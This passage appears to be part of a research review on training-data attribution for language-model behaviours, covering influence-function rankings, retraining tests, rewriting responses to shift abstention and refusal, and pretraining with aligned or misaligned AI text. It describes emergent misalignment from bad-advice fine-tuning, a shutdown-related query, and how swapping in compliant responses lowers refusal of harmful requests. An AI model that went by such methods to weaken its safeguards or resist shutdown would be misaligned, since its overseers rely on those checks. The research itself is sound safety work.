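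Scoring documents differently may make the ranking less sensitive to the choice of prompts. In one dataset with distractors, ranking by gradient dot products recovered only 1% of the relevant documents. This rose to 100% when Yu and colleagues took gradients of the log-odds instead of the log-probability and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. But the test used single-token answers about invented facts, and evidence for a disposition may be spread more evenly through a document.

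Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them, then asked about the articles in five ways. One version was a plain question. The others replaced many words with unrelated ones, put the question in a role-play, surrounded it with filler text, or asked it indirectly. An attribution method succeeded if it placed a valid source among its ten highest-ranked documents. Averaged over all models and versions, the best existing text-retrieval method succeeded 37.3% of the time, and a ranker trained for the task 52.2%.

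Li and colleagues conclude that tests with plain questions substantially understate how hard it is to find the source. They compared retrieval methods and learned rankers, but not influence functions. Each model also wrote new responses to the reworded questions, so the results combine the effects of the new question and the new response.

Other experiments change the text whose gradient one uses, but not a whole prompt set:

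- *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* deletes one word or word piece from a test input and measures how many of the top training examples stay the same. It does this for sentiment classification and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.
- *Select or Project?* (2026) paraphrases training examples and tests whether each paraphrase's gradient is closer to that of its original than to those of other examples with similar words.
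- Grosse and colleagues' Korean and Turkish versions of the shutdown query come closest to rewording a question about a behavior. But they only calculated new scores for ten English sequences and did not rank the corpus again for each language.

No published study appears to have reworded a whole prompt set and compared the resulting influence rankings for a behavior rate. A fairly simple test would be to write five versions of every prompt, compute a mean query gradient for each version of the set, and compare the five rankings by their top-$k$ overlap and by retraining. The differences would show how much the ranking depends on wording, provided that one also estimated the variation from sampling new responses to the same prompts.

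That variation can include disagreement about how to judge the responses. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how refusals change with the sampling seed and temperature, two judges classified about 35,000 responses as refusing, partly complying or complying, and agreed on 89.1% of them. Most rankings use a single judge, so new samples alone would not reveal this source of error.

### Randomness in training

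Training the same model again with a new seed also changes the ranking. Suppose the scores from two seeds were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the middle of the 0.75 to 0.85 range in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. The two rankings would then share about 65% of their top fifth of the 5,900 examples, but only 41 of their top 100. Removing the top fifth is therefore a more repeatable test than looking for a pattern in the top 100.

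Using more prompts does not solve this problem. Vary and colleagues point out that a single training run supplies the results for every prompt, so the noise is correlated across prompts. If the noise on any two prompts has a correlation of 0.3, averaging over a hundred prompts reduces its standard deviation by only 45%, compared with 90% if the noise were independent. An interval computed by resampling prompts with only one trained model will therefore be too narrow. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) found that intervals for reward models, which score responses for use in training, were wider when computed by resampling both the prompts and three training seeds than when computed by resampling only the prompts.

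Averaging scores from several trained models reduces the noise. Vary and colleagues tested how much this improves predictions of retraining results, and found that two models were usually enough to forecast the accuracy of a larger group to within 0.008. Scores from some methods also vary less between runs than others. *f-INE* (2025) divides the standard deviation of each example's score across three runs by the absolute value of its mean. Averaged over the dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for the paper's own method than for LESS.

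In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat this randomness as part of what attribution should predict. Training on the same dataset can produce different models, so a measurement such as a behavior rate has a distribution over training runs. Removing a document can change that distribution's mean, variance or whole shape. They measure changes in shape with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

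In their method, one first trains several models on the full dataset. For run $r$, let $f_r$ be the measurement and $\mathcal I_r(z)$ the influence score of document $z$. The predicted measurement without the document is

$$f_r-\frac{\mathcal I_r(z)}{N}$$

One then compares the predicted values with the original ones. For example, suppose a model has a behavior rate of 0.1 after one training run and 0.3 after another. If the predicted effect of removing a group of documents is to raise the first rate by 0.05 and lower the second by 0.05, the predicted rates are 0.15 and 0.25. The average is still 0.2, but the difference between the runs is half as large. Averaging the scores over the runs would give these documents a score of zero, although they make the result of training less predictable.

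Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in a small regression task. The training point whose removal most changed the distribution of predictions was not the one whose removal most changed the average. Removing it made the predictions much more uncertain but changed the average only modestly. They also used influence functions on a handwritten-digit classifier to choose examples whose removal would reduce the variance between runs, and retraining without those examples did reduce it.

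They also offer a reason why influence scores often fail to predict the effect of removing a single example. The removal changes the distribution so little that comparing two runs mostly shows noise, and detecting the difference takes many runs. A low correlation with such a test therefore does not necessarily mean the method failed. They prove, under assumptions that do not require a unique minimum, that tracing a document's effect through a long training run gives nearly the same answer as the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later extended the experiments to vision transformers and image-generating diffusion models, but have not tested the approach on a language model's behavior rate.

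## Retraining tests on broad assistant behaviors

The misalignment in the bad-advice experiments came from narrow datasets that researchers had written for the purpose. Most of an assistant's habits, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of a question, appear during training on a broad mixture of data, and nobody knows in advance which documents produce them. Rosser and Lee tested whether removing top-ranked documents weakens such habits. For nearly all the habits they tried, removing those documents worked no better than removing random ones.

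### Seven behaviors and four rankings

Rosser and Lee started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished pretraining and mid-training. OLMo's mid-training is a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of more selective data, concentrated on mathematics, code, instruction following and written-out reasoning. They fine-tuned this model with a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data used to train OLMo's own reasoning assistant.

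They chose seven behaviors on which the fine-tuned and mid-trained models differed:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

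For each behavior, they wrote 100 questions and a scoring rubric, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied to the responses. They then ranked all the training examples using four methods: EK-FAC, a probe, the change in activations that fine-tuning caused, and a language-model judge that read each example. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal.

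Only refusal clearly responded to targeted removal. Removing the probe's top examples seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behavior, so the training run had probably failed to produce a working assistant.

Most surprisingly, removing 2,500 documents selected for the feelings behavior didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples, or 50 documents, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee don't report how many of the 50 were among the 2,500, so a simple keyword filter would have been a useful check.

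They also removed increasing amounts of data, following the judge's ranking for both-sides answers. The behavior weakened as the dataset shrank, but removing data at random weakened it just as much.

The tests could have missed small effects. Each score is based on 100 responses, and Rosser and Lee mention no repeated training runs. For a yes-or-no behavior with a rate near 50%, the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, even without variation between runs. Removing the most influential fifth of the career advice lowered misalignment by only about 5 points, and these tests couldn't reliably detect an effect of that size.

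The judge's instructions may also have hurt its ranking. The instructions were to ignore each document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical compliance. Those signs have little to do with bold text, although the same instructions worked well for finding bad financial advice.

### Training without the relevant documents

Rosser and Lee also trained some models only on coding problems and others only on reasoning and science problems. Six of the seven behaviors still appeared, although bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture. The exception was refusal, which did not increase. Coding problems presumably contain few distressed users or political disputes, so the models didn't seem to need examples of these behaviors to start showing them.

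For refusal, Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of documents from the probe's and judge's rankings to the coding data. Refusal came back, at a higher level than in the model trained on the full mixture without the top 10% of documents. Together with the removal results, this is good evidence that the selected documents teach refusal, although Rosser and Lee report no control in which they added random documents.

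Rosser and Lee could test bold text without relying on any ranking. They removed the double asterisks that mark it in the training documents and trained again. The share of responses with bold text did not fall.

A reader who attempted a quick, informal replication with Claude's help got a different result. Removing the asterisks reduced bold text when the edit covered the right documents, and the reader believed that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding examples. In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of responses, whereas in the original experiment the rate rose from 29% to 96%. The reader suggested that different questions might explain this difference and warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways. The bold-text result needs a proper replication before it can support strong conclusions.

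### Differences from the bad-advice experiments

Filtering with the probe or the judge worked much better on Rosser and Lee's mixture of bad financial advice and harmless conversations, where it removed most or all of the misalignment. Both methods can therefore find the documents responsible for a behavior in at least one setting. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even on this mixture, so its failure on the assistant behaviors is less informative.

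In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, selecting training data by influence scores changed misalignment more than selecting it with a safety classifier. *Concept Influence* also reports that removing top-ranked examples reliably reduced misalignment. The table compares the design of Paulo and colleagues' main experiment with Rosser and Lee's.

| | Bad advice | Assistant behaviors |
|---|---|---|
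| Model before fine-tuning | An assistant that was rarely misaligned | A mid-trained model that already showed some of the behaviors |
| Training data | 5,900 pieces of bad advice in one domain | About 25,000 examples from many domains |
| Share removed | 20% | 10% or 25% |
| Alternative to influence scores | A general safety classifier | A judge and a probe for each behavior |
| Evaluation | 5,280 responses from 12 models per condition | 100 responses per behavior |

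Influence scores beat a classifier in Paulo and colleagues' project but lost to a judge in Rosser and Lee's. These results are compatible because the classifier and the judge were not equally strong alternatives. Paulo and colleagues point out that the classifier's probabilities were not calibrated for ranking examples that are all harmful, and they think better baselines may exist. Rosser and Lee's judge, by contrast, had a rubric for the exact behavior.

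The starting model may matter more. Fine-tuning on bad advice gave the model a behavior it had hardly shown before, so the cause had to be in the fine-tuning data. If a model already has a behavior, that behavior may not come from any document in the fine-tuning data.

### Four explanations for failed removal

Rosser and Lee consider whether the effect is spread thinly over all the data, or whether the behavior already existed and fine-tuning only brought it out. Wrong scores or redundant documents could also explain the result. The four explanations lead to different predictions.

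| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The scores are wrong | A better ranking, or a direct edit of the relevant documents, would reduce the behavior |
| Many documents teach the same thing | Removal has little effect until few of those documents remain, and then the behavior drops sharply |
| The effect is spread over all the data | Any large enough part of the data produces the behavior, and no ranking beats random removal |
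| The behavior was already present | The model shows it before fine-tuning whenever it acts as an assistant, and unrelated assistant data brings it out |

Wrong scores can't be the whole explanation. The test with coding-only models used no scores, and those models still showed most of the behaviors. The edit to the bold text didn't use scores either, so it supports the same conclusion if its result holds up. The probe and judge also failed on behaviors for which relevant documents should be fairly easy to recognize.

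Removing 10% of the documents may do little because many of those that remain teach the same behavior. If the judge could recognize these redundant documents, following its ranking would remove them sooner than random removal would. The curves for both-sides answers under the two removal methods would then eventually separate, but they never did. It might be that no method recognizes the redundant documents, but that is hard to distinguish from an effect spread over all the data.

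The remaining two explanations make different predictions about the model before fine-tuning. These predictions are hard to test because the mid-trained model's responses often stray from the question. Only 14.5% of them scored above zero as usable assistant answers, compared with 49% for Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model and 98% for OLMo's published one. A low score for a behavior may therefore mean only that the model wasn't answering the question.

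Rosser and Lee dealt with this by starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, by comparing only usable answers. Both changes moved the mid-trained model closer to the fine-tuned one, and for some behaviors the difference disappeared. Clear differences remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviors that were weak or absent after coding-only training. In another test, they cut off the published model's responses just before a behavior appeared, then had that model and the mid-trained model continue them. Again, most of the behaviors seemed to be present before fine-tuning, while fine-tuning seemed to have taught refusal and validating feelings.

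The earlier-learning explanation therefore fits most of the behaviors and the success with refusal. It doesn't explain why removing documents fails to prevent the model from validating feelings, which it seems to learn during fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee acknowledge this and say that confirming their account would take further work.

If the model acquired these behaviors in mid-training, filtering should work better on a model that skipped mid-training. Rosser and Lee tested this for both-sides answers and validating feelings, training four times as long to get a coherent assistant. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the data. Training on a single category also reproduced the behaviors less fully. Both results support their account, but models with lower behavior scores were often worse assistants too, so some of the reduction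 may be unrelated to the targeted behavior.

OLMo's mid-training and fine-tuning data both include material from Tülu 3, an instruction dataset, so removing a document from the fine-tuning data may leave a near-copy in the mid-training data. When a commenter raised this overlap in the informal discussion of the post, one of the researchers replied that it was why they tested a model without mid-training. The researcher also agreed that the results don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

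Another commenter had seen a hidden preference persist despite the removal of every training sample that seemed to express it. The commenter guessed that barely visible features throughout the text make the model adopt a persona that has the preference. One of the researchers thought an expert on the subject might still see a slight slant in each document. Neither offered conclusive evidence. One test would be to fine-tune the same mid-trained model separately on responses from several assistants with different habits. The model's habits should vary with the dataset if the effect is spread over the data, but stay much the same if fine-tuning only brings out existing habits.

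In either case, an accurate influence ranking might still fail the retraining test. If every document contributes about equally, the top tenth contributes little more than a random tenth, and the order of the documents is mostly noise.

### Why accurate scores can mispredict the removal of a group

Even when documents do differ, correct scores for single documents can poorly predict the effect of a group. A group's influence score is defined as the sum of its documents' scores, but the effects of retraining do not necessarily add up this way.

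Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this with logistic regression, for which retraining gives an exact answer. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They made the groups coherent, for example by choosing examples with similar features or a high influence on the same test example. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was at least 0.89, but the predictions were usually too small.

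The predictions were too small because the influence formula uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing a group also removes its part of the curvature, so the remaining examples resist the change less. For $m$ identical examples in a simple two-class model, Koh and colleagues derive a more accurate estimate:

$$\text{effect of removing all } m\ \approx\ \frac{m\,e}{1-s}$$

Here $e$ is the predicted effect of removing one copy, and $s$ is roughly the share of the curvature in that example's direction that comes from the $m$ copies. Suppose 100 copies together supply 90% of this curvature and removing one has a predicted effect of 1. Removing 50 copies gives $s=0.45$ and an effect of about 91, compared with a prediction of 50. Removing all 100 gives an effect of 1,000, compared with a prediction of 100, and most of that effect comes from removing the last few copies.

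This kind of underestimation would make removal more effective than predicted, so it can't by itself explain Rosser and Lee's results. But it can distort a ranking, because removing the highest-scoring documents may leave a cluster of near-copies that matter only together. Koh and colleagues also construct cases where the predicted and actual effects have opposite signs. They don't know why the correlation is so high on real data or whether it holds for neural networks.

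*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a more extreme case, in which a behavior depends on a threshold. Suppose a model shows a behavior only if its training set contains more than 10 of 20 related documents, and each document has a 90% chance of being in the training set. One document makes a difference only when exactly 10 of the other 19 are present, so its average effect on the probability of the behavior is about 0.00003. The effects of ten documents sum to about 0.0003. Yet if all ten are deleted, the behavior goes from almost certain to impossible, an effect about 3,000 times as large as the sum.

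A sigmoid curve can replace the sharp threshold in this example. Saunshi and colleagues show that the effects of the documents then add up exactly if one measures the log-odds of the behavior instead of its probability. For instance, the log-odds could be $20\,(r-0.3)$, where $r$ is the share of the related documents still in the training set.

| Related documents removed | Log-odds | Probability of the behavior |
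|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | Over 99.99% |
| 25% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 70% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | −2 | 12% |

Scores for the log-odds would be exactly right in this example, as would their sums. But if a retraining test removed a quarter of the documents and measured only the behavior rate, the ranking would appear to have failed. Measuring the log-odds as well would show whether a ranking had identified the right documents but the test had removed too few of them.

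### Rewriting responses instead of removing them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether influential documents can be useful even when deleting them has no effect. The paper studies abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as one based on a false premise. Its measurement function is the average log-probability per token of abstaining answers to 300 such questions.

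They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture and ranked the examples with EK-FAC. They then took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses with stock abstentions or stock phrases of compliance. When they replaced responses, they kept the instructions the same. Every run used the same data order.

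Deleting the selected examples or giving them extra weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights, or half or twice as many examples, did not make the results more consistent. Rewriting their responses had much larger effects. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model abstained on after the selected responses were replaced with stock abstentions.

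| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top of ranking rewritten | Bottom of ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

As with Epifano's corrected answers, the predicted gain is larger when the old response scored lower, so examples at the bottom of the ranking should gain more. They did in three of the four models, but not in Gemma.

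Random rewriting adds just as many abstentions to the data, so the choice of examples matters. Luo and colleagues found that many of the selected examples involve unanswerable questions, including some that the original response answered anyway. Abstaining on these questions may teach the model when to abstain, while abstaining on random instructions mostly teaches it to abstain more often. The gains were also largest on the types of question they had used for attribution.

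The experiments compared EK-FAC with TRAK, gradient dot products, cosine similarity, gradient length, training loss and a probe for unanswerable questions. EK-FAC's selections had the largest lasting effects. The probe's selections worked about as well for reducing abstention but much less well for increasing it, probably because many of the selected examples already had abstaining responses. A language-model judge that looks for unanswerable questions with overconfident answers would be a harder baseline to beat.

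The gains came with less accurate abstention. Before rewriting, 77% of OLMo 2 7B's abstentions were on unanswerable questions, compared with 71% after rewriting the top-ranked examples and 68% after rewriting the bottom-ranked ones.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for safety refusals with OLMo 2 7B. Replacing top-ranked responses with refusals raised the safety score on one set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88, while replacing random ones raised it to 0.80. Replacing top-ranked responses with compliant phrases lowered the score to 0.33, but replacing random ones lowered it to 0.35, so the ranking made almost no difference there. The ranking mattered more on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where compliant phrases lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.42 when they replaced top-ranked responses and to 0.63 when they replaced random ones.

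The score on XSTest fell from 0.52 to 0.25 when refusals replaced the top-ranked responses. It also fell to 0.25 when compliant phrases replaced the same responses, so it can't be measuring needless refusals alone, though Luo and colleagues attribute the first drop to them.

These experiments show that influence scores can identify documents that are useful to rewrite when changing what a model learns, but not that those documents caused the original behavior. Rewriting the response to an instruction can teach the model to abstain even if the old response had no effect. Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction and don't treat rewriting as a test of the influence function's prediction. Their method also needs a clear alternative response, which is easy to write for refusal but less obvious for a political lean.

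### Filtering and adding text during pretraining

If a model acquires a disposition before fine-tuning, changing that disposition may require changing the earlier training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text about AI in that data. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data.

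One model used the unfiltered data. For another, a keyword blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and other documents from the same corpus replaced them. This removed most discussion of AI, along with text that describes intelligent nonhuman characters negatively. The last two models used the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic text, which showed AI systems choosing either misaligned or aligned actions in high-stakes situations.

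Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. A language model wrote 2,671 of them from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and the synthetic documents describe situations like those in these questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching synthetic documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

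| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most convincing, because both models received similar amounts of synthetic text in similar formats. The large difference on the textbook questions suggests that the aligned examples taught the model more than the answers to particular questions. The rates near 50% are harder to interpret, since a model choosing at random would also score 50%.

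The effect of filtering is less certain. Tice and colleagues did not train a model with a random 9.3% of documents replaced. Each condition had only one training run, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and their error bars show variation across question formats, not across runs.

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, versus 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model with misaligned examples was now less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. An influence score computed on the pretrained model could therefore have the wrong sign for the final assistant.

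Adding the aligned text late worked almost as well as adding it throughout pretraining, and used about a tenth as much synthetic text. After fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the aligned text was present throughout and 15.2% when it appeared only in the final billion tokens. The models with aligned text averaged two to four points lower across seven capability benchmarks.

The blocklist names characters such as Hal, so it would probably have removed the novel that ranked first for Grosse and colleagues' shutdown query. But the blocklist treats all flagged documents alike, and no published study appears to have chosen among them by averaged influence ranking and then repeated pretraining. Tice and colleagues propose using attribution to find the pretraining documents that most affect the final model. They also found that aligned text in pretraining did not protect a model against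 emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.
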